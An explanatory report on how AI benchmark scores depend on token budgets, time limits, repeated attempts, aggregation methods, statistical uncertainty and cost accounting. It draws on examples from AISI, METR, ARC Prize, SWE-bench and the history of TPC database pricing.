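A curve can level off because more tokens no longer help, or because something other than the token cap ended the attempts. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has a clear example of the second cause, in this case a time limit. The benchmark asks an agent to write tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for another model. The agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with the default limit of 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes.

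The agent needed the extra time to run the other model on its drafts and adjust their difficulty. With the time limit still at 45 minutes, raising the token cap would not have helped, and a plot of performance against the token cap would have looked flat. The time limit also affected which kind of task the agent seemed best at, since a different group of tasks ranked first at 180 minutes.

McFadyen and colleagues re-ran any attempt that hit their 90-minute limit on a single reply. They also ended an attempt if the model submitted three or more answers in a row that a second model judged equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended every attempt on HealthBench and 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro. None of these HealthBench attempts used up the nominal cap of 10 million tokens.

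The flat HealthBench curve shows that models ran out of new answers under this prompt. It provides little evidence of what they could do with 10 million tokens of productive work, such as consulting medical literature, which they had no tools to do. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the attempts without feedback used their whole budget, which is consistent with its curve still rising.

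An attempt that reaches its token limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly reached its token limit on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, but much larger budgets barely improved its success rate. The model was probably using tokens without getting closer to a solution.

A report can help readers tell these cases apart by stating how many attempts were still running at each budget and how many ended in each way. Suppose that 80 attempts are still running at 5 million tokens and none of them succeeds by 10 million. The true success rate in that range is then probably below 4%, which is good evidence of a plateau for this harness. The same result from only three attempts would be almost no evidence. Where a timeout or turn limit ended many attempts, the tester should double that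 limit on a sample of tasks and check whether the score changes.

### Whether a curve should replace the single score

AISI argues for plotting performance against compute mainly because the curves can inform decisions about risk. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous capability. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown also proposes such curves, arguing that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety. He wants the frameworks that companies use to prepare for dangerous capabilities to account for realistic use of large budgets.

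Cost is the most obvious objection. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is cheap for one attempt. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. This is a minor expense for a large developer but might be a noticeable one for a university group comparing ten models. The cost also rises quickly with the token cap. If every doubling of the cap adds the same number of points, each further gain of that size costs as much as all the tokens before it.

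Sceptics can also cite *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that inference scaling has diminishing returns and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Diminishing returns are compatible with AISI's findings. A model that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens needs 9 million extra tokens to gain 10 points from a base of 1 million, and another 90 million to gain the next 10. Its performance curve looks almost flat on an ordinary scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. The claim of a general plateau is harder to defend, because all ten models were still improving on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens.

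Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens. All four kept finding better solutions, but when results were combined across problems, every agent eventually improved more slowly than it would have by making fresh, independent attempts. A sweep based on single long runs can therefore understate what the same number of tokens could achieve.

Curves also make it harder to say which model is best. METR reviews several ways to reduce a curve to one number, such as the spending needed to reach a fixed score or the gain from each tenfold increase in spending. None of them settles which model is better when the curves cross. In the invented example, Model A needs fewer tokens to reach 30%, but only Model B reaches 50%.

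Most reports should show both a headline score and, beside it, the curve of scores across budgets. The headline can be the score at a budget chosen before the test to suit the claim. If two models change rank within the tested range, the sentence that names the winner should include the budget.

The budget on the horizontal axis is the least settled part. Providers can store, or cache, the history that an agent rereads at every step to avoid processing it again. Liu and colleagues counted cached text towards their budget of 100 million tokens. In one set of runs, the shortest session reached that total after about 3 million uncached tokens. Two reports could therefore give token counts for the same run that differ by a factor of more than 30, depending on whether they include cached text.

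Liu and colleagues note that, once runs are long enough, changing which tokens are counted moves an agent's curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. When two systems are compared, however, their curves may move by different amounts, so the point where they cross can shift or disappear. Testers should therefore log new input, cached input and output tokens separately, so that readers can redraw the curves using whichever count they need. Performance can also be plotted against money or time, and METR argues that the total cost should include expenses such as running experiments.

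### A cheaper minimum of three budgets

A tester who cannot run a full sweep can still report scores at the usual budget, half the cap, and the cap, with the cap at least ten times the usual budget. The difference between the scores at the usual budget and the cap is the total gain from extra compute. The difference between the scores at half the cap and the cap shows how much performance is still rising near the cap.

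Most of the cost comes from attempts that fail at the usual budget and then keep going, and the tester can save money by continuing only some of them. In the invented example, Model B solves 36 of the 200 tasks with 1 million tokens and fails 164. The tester picks 50 of the failures at random and resumes them from their saved state, up to 10 million tokens. If 15 of the 50 succeed by 5 million and 21 by 10 million, the estimated scores are

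18% + 82% × 15/50 = 42.6% at 5 million tokens, and

18% + 82% × 21/50 = 52.4% at 10 million.

These estimates are close to the true values of 42% and 52%, and the tester has continued 50 attempts instead of 164. At the cap, the score is still rising by about 33 points per tenfold increase in budget, far too fast for a plateau. The harness must be able to save and resume an attempt, and the report has to state the sample size. Sampling alone gives the final score a margin of error of about 11 points.

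This shortcut is much worse at detecting a slow rise. Model A solves only two more tasks at 10 million tokens than at 5 million. A random sample of 50 of its 140 failures would miss both about 41% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the curve was flat. Testing at three budgets also gives only a rough estimate of where two curves cross. For these two models, the tester would learn that the lead changes somewhere between 1 million and 5 million tokens, so a customer planning to use 3 million couldn't tell which model would do better.

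Testing at more budgets below the cap cannot reveal a success that needs more compute than the cap allows. On a pass-or-fail task that needs that much compute, the model scores zero at all three budgets and its score is not rising at the cap, exactly as on a task it could never do.

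## Reporting attempts, selection and averaging

Many published scores combine several attempts at each task, and the way testers combine them can change a score as much as a larger token budget would. Reports often leave the method out. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 34 did not report the number of independent attempts at each task, and 28 did not report how many answers the model could submit. Each attempt is a fresh start, and a model may submit several answers within one attempt.

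### Five scores from the same five runs

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem five times. The correct answer is 42, and the model answers 42, 17, 42, 30 and 8. A tester could score these runs in at least five ways:

| Measure | How the tester gets it | Score on this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | Run the model once and mark the answer | 100% with the first run, 0% with the second |
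| Mean over repeated runs | Mark every run and take the average | 40% |
| pass@3 | Estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct | 90% |
| Majority vote | Mark only the most common answer | 100% |
| Best-of-5 with a selector | Let a program or a model choose one of the five answers, and mark that one | 100% with a perfect selector, 40% on average with a random one |

Single-attempt accuracy and the mean over repeated runs both estimate pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, but the mean depends less on luck.

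The majority vote picks the correct answer here because the wrong answers all differ. If the model had answered 17 in each of its three failed runs, 17 would have won the vote and the score would be 0%, even though two of the five runs were correct. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two correct repairs to the same software rarely match line by line.

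A selector might be a test suite, a second model or the same model reviewing its own work. The report should name the selector and state what information it had, because a selector with access to the answer key turns best-of-n into pass@n.

### Calculating pass@k

If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the standard estimate, which McFadyen and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and others, is

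pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. So C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the chance that k runs picked at random all failed.

In the example, n is 5 and c is 2, so three runs failed. Pass@1 is therefore 1 − 3/5 = 40%. Of the ten possible sets of three runs, only one contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 90%.

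The shortcut 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% underestimates pass@3 on average. If the true chance of success is 40%, the true pass@3 is indeed 78.4%. Over many sets of five runs, the formula averages 78.4%, but the shortcut averages only 70.0% because the observed success rate varies from set to set. The formula's estimate from any one set is still rough, since one fewer success would have reduced the 90% to 60%.

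The tester has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because a benchmark's pass@k can't be calculated from its mean score alone. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same mean score as a model with a 40% chance on every task, but the first has a pass@3 of 40% and the second has a pass@3 of 78.4%.

### Who recognises the right answer

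A pass@k score describes usable performance only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, as a programmer with a good test suite can. When no one can tell, as with ten different medical diagnoses, a score based on a majority vote or a realistic selector is more informative because it includes the step of choosing an answer.

Pass@k can be very misleading on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. McFadyen and colleagues let their models submit repeatedly, so they removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

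Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N. McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam. When they compared it with two stronger graders, they found that it had wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers. At that rate, false acceptances could add at most about 0.5 points over 10 answers and 4.9 points over 100. A grader that wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers could add up to 2 points for a single attempt and up to 18 points over ten.

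### What resubmission and feedback add

AISI's experiment, with and without oracle feedback, also measured how much models gain from submitting again within one attempt. Without feedback, the harness replied only that it had saved the answer. The table gives the gain from the first submission to the best one, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback | Average |
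|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

Two reports on the same model could therefore differ by 6 to 17 points just because one counted the first submission and the other counted the best. Three or four submissions were enough to get 90% of the gain from repeated submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

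Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where such feedback is also least realistic, because a user with a hard research question seldom has access to someone who knows the answer. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most appropriate where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

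Even the gains without feedback depend on someone recognising the right answer, because the tester credited the best submission. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept a correct answer once they had it, so counting the last submission should lower the success rate only slightly.

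A report that gives the best-submission score should also give the last-submission score, and label both. In a small pilot, a language model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the difference between the two scores on some benchmarks, so part of that gain may be achievable in practice.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed token budget in different ways. They compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that each got a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. These are the averages across six models at each benchmark's token cap:

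| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. On the other three, the model uses tools and builds on earlier steps, so a short attempt may end before making useful progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts overtook one only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. The benefit tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the sample of 12 problems is too small for a firm conclusion.

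The HealthBench difference is probably too large. The benchmark's grader gives a score rather than a pass or fail, and the team counted any score at or above the median of 0.38 as a success. Compared with two stronger graders, it scored 17% of submissions too high by more than 0.20 and 18% too low by more than 0.20. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true for an average but not for pass@10, where one generous grade is enough to count a task as solved even if another attempt is graded too harshly.

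The comparison also shows why a report has to define an attempt. Each attempt in this experiment could include many submissions, and the team pooled attempts with and without oracle feedback to get up to ten per task. They justify the pooling by noting that the first submission comes before any feedback, but their score also counts later submissions. Their "pass@1" of 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore not comparable with a leaderboard pass@1 based on one answer per question.

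### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2%. Pro is the same model but reasons in parallel, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The position paper *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* objects that leaderboards list both results as "GPT-5.5". A reader who sees 57.2% under that name would expect too much of the ordinary product, and one who sees the two scores in succession might think OpenAI had improved the model.

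The Pro result also involved tools, so the 15.8-point gap does not isolate the value of parallel reasoning either. Results from the 2025 launch of xAI's Grok 4 show the two effects separately. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents. Tools added 13.2 points and the extra agents added 5.8. The split may be different for GPT-5.5, but the example shows that tools can account for most of such a gap.

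Leaderboards can keep the product name and add the settings that changed, as in "GPT-5.5 Pro, parallel reasoning, with tools: 57.2%". They should also note when the provider does not disclose how many parallel attempts it runs or how it selects the answer.

### Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks, and Anthropic has repeatedly changed how it runs them. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, with tools for running commands, editing files and planning. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It apparently kept that setup for Claude Opus 4.5, and it averaged that model's score over 5 trials. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, at maximum reasoning effort.

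These changes differ greatly in importance. Leaving out 11 tasks can shift a score only slightly. A model that solves 70% of 489 tasks would score between 68.5% and 70.7% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 11. Going from 5 trials to 25 makes the average less noisy but does not systematically raise or lower it. Turning reasoning on can raise the score substantially, so a table that puts Opus 4.5 next to Opus 4.6 compares two settings as well as two models.

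Other companies' methods also differ. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks and averaged over four trials, while Google averaged Gemini 3's results over ten. Each choice is defensible, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for every change. But a company that changes its method should re-run at least one earlier model with the new method, as METR did when it revised its time-horizon tasks. Readers could then see how much of the increase came from the change in method.

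### Grok 3's majority vote

The best-known dispute over aggregation dates from February 2025, when xAI announced in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. xAI labelled the result "cons@64" without explaining the term. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) says it means "consensus at 64". The model answers each problem 64 times, and only its most common answer is graded.

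Critics pointed out that the ranking changed when each model had a single attempt. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini then scored below OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, and that Grok 3 was slightly behind o1 at medium effort. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Tech Edition noted that those charts had mostly compared OpenAI's models with each other. An independent researcher then charted nearly every model's score at cons@64.

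The 93.3% was a legitimate result for a system that votes. Unlike pass@64, voting needs no answer key, so a user willing to pay for 64 samples could get the same performance. The comparison was unfair because it put a score from voting beside scores from single attempts. xAI also told users to press a "Think" button to use the model's reasoning, but didn't say whether the button would give them 64 samples or one.

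A report that uses majority voting should give the number of samples per vote and the single-attempt score, and use the same number of samples for every model it compares. Readers need this information to compare OpenAI's AIME results for o1 and o3, because OpenAI cut its majority vote from 64 samples to 8 between the two models.

### Uncertainty from tasks and from runs

A score can be off because the model was lucky in a particular run, or because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it. Repeating the test reduces only the first kind of error. For N tasks with R runs of each, the standard error of the mean score is

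SE = √((B + W/R) / N),

where B is the variance in the model's true success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Its expected score is 50%, B is 0.20 and W is 0.05. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

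| Runs of each task | For tasks like these | For a repeat on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The middle column applies to claims about the kind of work the tasks represent. For these claims, more runs barely help, so the tester needs more tasks. The last column leaves out B and applies to claims about this exact benchmark, such as that a harness update changed the score.

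Testers can calculate the figure in the middle column without knowing B and W by averaging the runs of each task, taking the standard deviation of the 100 averages and dividing it by √100. A common mistake is to treat five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent results, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.6. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this in their regressions by grouping each task's runs together when they calculate standard errors. For the last column, testers take the standard deviation of the five whole-benchmark scores and divide it by √5.

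When two models take the same test, the tester should compare them using the difference in their scores on each task. Suppose, in one run each, Model A solves 12 tasks that Model B fails, Model B solves 7 that Model A fails, and they agree on the other 81. Model A leads by 5 points, with a standard error of about 4.3. If both models solve around half the tasks, treating their scores as independent would give a standard error of about 7. The lead is inconclusive either way, but by using the per-task differences, the tester could detect a real difference with far fewer tasks.

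### Repetition rules and the best run

Scores vary from run to run, so a tester can choose which one to report. Suppose the model in the example scores 47%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 53% in five complete runs. A developer that publishes only the 53% score gains 3 points over the mean without breaking any rule about settings. Rules about repeated runs can limit this selection.

SPEC lets a tester run each program three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower time. Either way, a single lucky run cannot become the result, and a tester who skips the third run gets a slightly worse score on average. All runs on a results page must also come from one session, so a tester cannot combine the best times from different days. The rules do not appear to stop a tester from repeating the whole session and publishing the best one. That would matter more for AI than for hardware, where SPEC expects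 only a small variation between runs.

SPEC's method also needs adapting, because the median of three pass-or-fail results is a pass whenever at least two runs pass. Applied to each task, it would count a task the model solves 30% of the time as solved only 22% of the time, and one it solves 80% of the time as solved 90% of the time. Taking the worse of two runs would measure consistency, because the model would have to succeed twice. A tester who wants ordinary accuracy should use the mean over all runs, or the median of the whole-benchmark scores.

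ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average, so there are no other runs to choose from unless someone discards a disappointing run and starts again. ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* provides some protection against that by barring sponsors from having results withheld and committing the foundation to say when it has left out a reasoning level and why. But one run gives no direct measure of how much the score would change in a second. Quoting the highest score from six effort levels also reintroduces some selection. If all six were equally good, the best of six single runs would be about 1.3 run-to-run standard deviations too high on average.

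Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* publishes the number of repeats for each of the nine tests in its index of model performance. It runs the 3,000 questions of one knowledge test once, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, and a set of 40 hard science problems five times. Publishing these numbers makes it harder to stop repeating a test when the score looks good, because readers can check that every model received the same number of repeats. Most of the repeats go to the tests where a single run would be noisiest. One exception is AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks and a weight of 15% in the index but is run only once. Repeats can't make up for a small benchmark. With the same mix of easy, impossible and uncertain tasks as in the example, five repeats of 40 problems would reduce the standard error only from 7.9 points to 7.2, compared with 0.9 for one run of 3,000 questions.

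The number of repeats is most useful when the report also gives a rule for handling failed runs. Suppose a developer plans ten runs, loses three to server faults and reports the average of five. There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven valid runs, and a reader cannot tell whether the developer chose them for their scores. The report should give the number of runs planned, started and completed, and explain any omissions.

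A full statement for the example model would be: "The model solved 50% of the 100 tasks per attempt, averaged over five planned runs with scores from 47% to 53%. It submitted one answer per attempt and received no feedback. The standard error is 4.6 points for similar tasks and 1.0 point for repeating the evaluation on the same tasks. We excluded no runs."

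## Accounting for tokens, money and time

A system that takes a majority vote over 64 samples uses about 64 times as many tokens as one that answers once, so readers need to know what resources went into a score. A tester can report these in tokens, money or time, and the choice can change which system looks more efficient.

### What to count

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Storing text in the provider's cache costs 25% more than the input price, and rereading it costs 90% less.

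Suppose an agent based on Astra works through a task in 50 steps, starting from a prompt of 20,000 tokens. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, a tool returns another 1,000, and the model rereads the whole history before continuing. With caching, the bill is:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3,332,000 | $1.00 | $3.33 |
| New input, stored in the cache | 118,000 | $12.50 | $1.48 |
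| Output, including reasoning | 50,000 | $50.00 | $2.50 |
| Total | 3,500,000 | | $7.31 |

The total is 3.5 million tokens if a token is counted every time the model reads it, but 119,000 if each token is counted once. Without caching, the same run would cost $37. A report that gives only the token total therefore leaves the cost uncertain by a factor of five. It should give each row separately, and list reasoning and visible output tokens separately if the provider reports both.

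Tools can add charges, such as a fee for each web search or the rent for a computer to run code. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) adds these charges to the price of the tokens when calculating the cost of an attempt.

The system's cost includes any selector that chooses between several answers, because a user would have to pay for it too. A grader that only marks the final answers is part of the test, so its cost belongs in a separate total for the evaluation. TPC (2023) draws a similar line in its pricing specification for database benchmarks, which leaves out the computers that simulate users unless they also do other work for the system. By the same logic, a grader that gives the model oracle feedback belongs in the system's cost.

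The evaluation total should also include failed attempts, since users pay for those too. If a server fault ends an attempt and the tester restarts it, the total should include the tokens used before the fault. The report should also give the number of restarts, because users may encounter the same faults.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer. In simulations described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Time is a poor measure of compute if attempts run in parallel, as they did in the o3 preview's larger run, so a report should also give the number of parallel attempts.

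### Why tokens and dollars disagree

Whether Astra is more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or dollars. Astra's prices are 2.5 times those of Sol, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Astra is therefore cheaper only if it uses less than 40% as many tokens, assuming the same mix of token types. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol, cost about the same and scored 2 points higher. On its general index, both models scored 61, and Astra used fewer tokens but cost more because of its higher prices.

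Dollar figures suit buyers better, but they go out of date. *Price and the TPC* (Huppler, 2010) reports that the lowest price on TPC-C, a benchmark that counts new orders processed per minute, fell from $2,462 for each order per minute in 1992 to $0.39 in 2010. The TPC eventually multiplied the price/performance figure for another benchmark, TPC-H, by 1,000 to keep it useful. AI costs can fall faster. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems halved every few months in the year to February 2025.

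A report should therefore give the date of the price list behind each cost, and the token counts so that readers can update the cost. If Astra's prices all fell by 60%, a reader could use the table above to calculate that the 50-step run would now cost $2.92. An unreleased model may have no public price. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some costs as provisional estimates based on the prices of Gemini 3 Pro.

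### How the TPC made price part of the result

The TPC requires vendors to publish the price of the tested system with its performance. In an example from TPC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system that costs $859,100 and processes 1,562 new orders per minute has a price/performance of $859,100 / 1,562, or $550 for each order per minute. Huppler, the TPC's chairman at the time, argued that publishing the price exposes expensive memory or custom software that a performance figure alone would hide.

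Version 2.9.0 of the pricing specification, from February 2023, requires the sponsor (the company publishing the result) to price all the hardware, software licences and rented cloud services in the system. Unless the benchmark sets another period, the price must also include three years of maintenance, with round-the-clock cover and a response to faults within four hours. The sponsor cannot price only part of a machine. If the test system has 2 terabytes of memory, the price must cover all of it, even if software limits the test to 1 terabyte.

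The price must also be available to any customer. TPC allows standard volume discounts but bans individually negotiated discounts, clearance sales and special rates for schools or government. TPC's *Third Party Pricing Guideline* suggests checking this by asking a different salesperson about a configuration with 5% more of some components. The discount should be similar.

Each result also has an availability date, by which customers must be able to buy every part of the system. The date can be up to 185 days after the sponsor submits the report. If the date slips past that limit, the sponsor must withdraw the result. This lets a vendor publish results for a product that is about to ship, but not for one it may never sell.

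If price increases after publication make the price/performance figure at least 2% worse, the sponsor has 30 days to submit a new figure but doesn't have to repeat the test.

### Cheap terminals and large discounts

Many of these rules respond to earlier abuses. TPC-A required ten terminals for each transaction per second and, according to Shanley, included them in the price. Cutting the price of a terminal by $100 therefore cut the cost of each transaction per second by $1,000, without improving the computer. Vendors soon created special low-cost terminals. Shanley, then the TPC's chief operations officer, admitted to Computer Business Review that making the cheapest terminal had become a game.

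The TPC responded by removing terminals from the price. TPC (2001) later also removed the terminal network's hubs and switches from the TPC-C price, and cut the maintenance included in that price from five years to three. It declared old and new results not comparable, but let vendors convert old results by repricing them.

Discounts were harder to deal with. Prickett Morgan (2004), in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon*, describes "large systems" discounts of up to 40 or 50%, which typical customers could get only in the most competitive situations. A 50% discount on a whole system halves its price/performance figure. In 2004 the TPC's members agreed that vendors must show the discount on each component and use the price for a single purchase. The first version of the common pricing specification followed in February 2005.

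Vendors could still choose favourable terms. IT Market Strategy's *Additional Caveats Obscure Oracle’s TPC Benchmark* (2009) relays an IBM product manager's complaint that Oracle, a rival, had priced a three-year software licence while IBM had priced a permanent one with fuller support. A three-year licence looks cheap under a rule that counts three years of costs, but a customer who keeps the system for a fourth year has to pay again. Huppler, who also worked for IBM, proposed in 2010 that the TPC require permanent licences.

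The TPC's ban on benchmark specials also covers prices. Reviewers look for signs such as a discount that few customers can get, and decide on the balance of evidence. Huppler says the best way to verify a price is to find someone who has paid it, which is difficult when few customers would buy the tested configuration. For example, the cheapest TPC-C system in 2010 served 240,000 simulated users. The TPC's price leaves out staff, electricity and downtime.

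AI testers can avoid most of these disputes because many providers publish a price per token. ARC Prize Foundation calculates costs from public retail prices, which is a good general rule. A tester should ignore free credits, private discounts and short promotions, and state whether the cost assumes caching. The equivalent of the TPC's availability date is the first day any customer can buy access to the tested model version at the price used in the calculation.

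### Expected cost per success

A cheap model that usually fails can cost more to use than an expensive one that usually succeeds. Suppose an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, and the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The user always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

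1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p,

so the expected cost per success is C/p. Erol and colleagues call this the cost-of-pass.

If one model costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, its expected cost per success is $4 / 0.10 = $40. If a second model costs $15 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, its expected cost per success is $15 / 0.50 = $30. The second model is cheaper per success even though each attempt costs nearly four times as much. Its cost is also more predictable. With the first model, about one user in eight would spend $80 on 20 attempts and still have no correct answer.

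C has to include the cost of failed attempts. If the first model's successful attempts cost $1.30 each and its failed ones $4.30, the average is still $4. A tester who divided $1.30 by the 10% success rate would report $13 per success instead of $40.

Erol and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2024 and early 2025. For each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, they assumed the user would choose the model or a human expert, whichever had the lower expected cost. The average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, which is very cheap per token, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model with a higher price per token. They also found that majority voting and asking a model to revise its own answers rarely justified the extra cost.

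### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula, cost per attempt divided by success rate, applies to one task at a time. Suppose Model A costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 10% of the time on a hard one. Dividing $4 by the average success rate of 50% gives $8 per success. But the easy task costs $4.44 per success and the hard one $40, for an average of $22.22.

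Model B costs $6 per attempt and succeeds half the time on both tasks, so each task costs $12 to solve on average. A user who needs both tasks solved would pay $24 with Model B and about $44 with Model A. Dividing the cost per attempt by the average success rate nevertheless makes Model A look cheaper, at $8 to Model B's $12.

The $8 figure is correct for a user who tries each task once and abandons the failures. A user might work that way when searching thousands of programs for any bug, but can't when they have to repair a particular one.

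If a model never solves a task, the expected cost of a solution is infinite. Small samples can't reliably show that a model never solves a task, because one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. A report should therefore give the share of tasks with no successes separately from the average cost of the others. Erol and colleagues keep their averages finite by having a human expert take over where the model is too expensive.

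The formula also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost. If checking each answer costs $10 in a professional's time, the $4-per-attempt model costs ($4 + $10) / 0.10 = $140 per success, and the $15 model costs ($15 + $10) / 0.50 = $50. Imperfect checks further favour the $15 model. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, the first accepted answer will be wrong about 31% of the time with the $4 model and 5% of the time with the $15 model.

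### ARC Prize's costs and its $10,000 limit

More reasoning can reduce the total cost. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, the run cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at max effort, or 46% less. With the Provider Adapter harness, the cost fell with each increase in effort.

ARC Prize does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that the model makes fewer moves and so rereads its history less often. Suppose the agent in the 50-step example needed 100 steps at a lower effort setting. Because the history grows with each step, the agent would read 11.9 million tokens instead of 3.45 million, and the bill would rise from $7.31 to $19.41. If higher effort cut the task back to 50 steps but tripled the output at each step, and the harness discarded the extra reasoning afterwards, the bill would be $12.31, or 37% less than for the 100 lower-effort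 steps.

Low effort does not fit this explanation well. With the Standard harness it cost $38,166, less than medium, and had the lowest score of all. The number of moves and tokens in each game would show whether the model made fewer moves or used fewer tokens per move. Dividing these costs by the scores would not give a cost per success, because the ARC-AGI-3 score depends partly on the number of moves and is not a success rate.

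All of these costs conflict with the ARC Prize Foundation's written rules. Its testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and its leaderboard notes limit the leaderboard to systems that cost less than that. All 12 Astra runs cost more, for a total of $358,503. The policy makes no exception for ARC-AGI-3, and at least part of it was written after the Astra tests, since it describes both harnesses and links to Astra's results.

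ARC Prize calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from sponsors, so it may have spent less than the published amounts. Its policy does not specify whether the cap applies to the retail cost or to actual spending. Comparing Astra's scores with those of other models could be unfair if ARC Prize held the other models to $10,000, though Astra's scores would be no less accurate. ARC Prize should publish the limit that applied to each run.

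### Comparing human and agent spending

A buyer may also want to know whether an agent is cheaper than a person. In its July 2026 note, METR compares s_A(x), the score an agent reaches by spending x, with s_H(x), the score a person reaches for the same amount.

As an invented example, suppose a person gains 1 point for every $100, so s_H(x) = x/100. The agent makes quick progress and then slows down, with s_A(x) = √x / 2. METR describes several ways to compare such curves:

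- The relative cost at a fixed score is the person's cost divided by the agent's. A score of 5 points costs $500 from the person and $100 from the agent, so the ratio is 5. At 50 points the costs are $5,000 and $10,000, and the ratio is 0.5.
- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Here it is $2,500, where both score 25.
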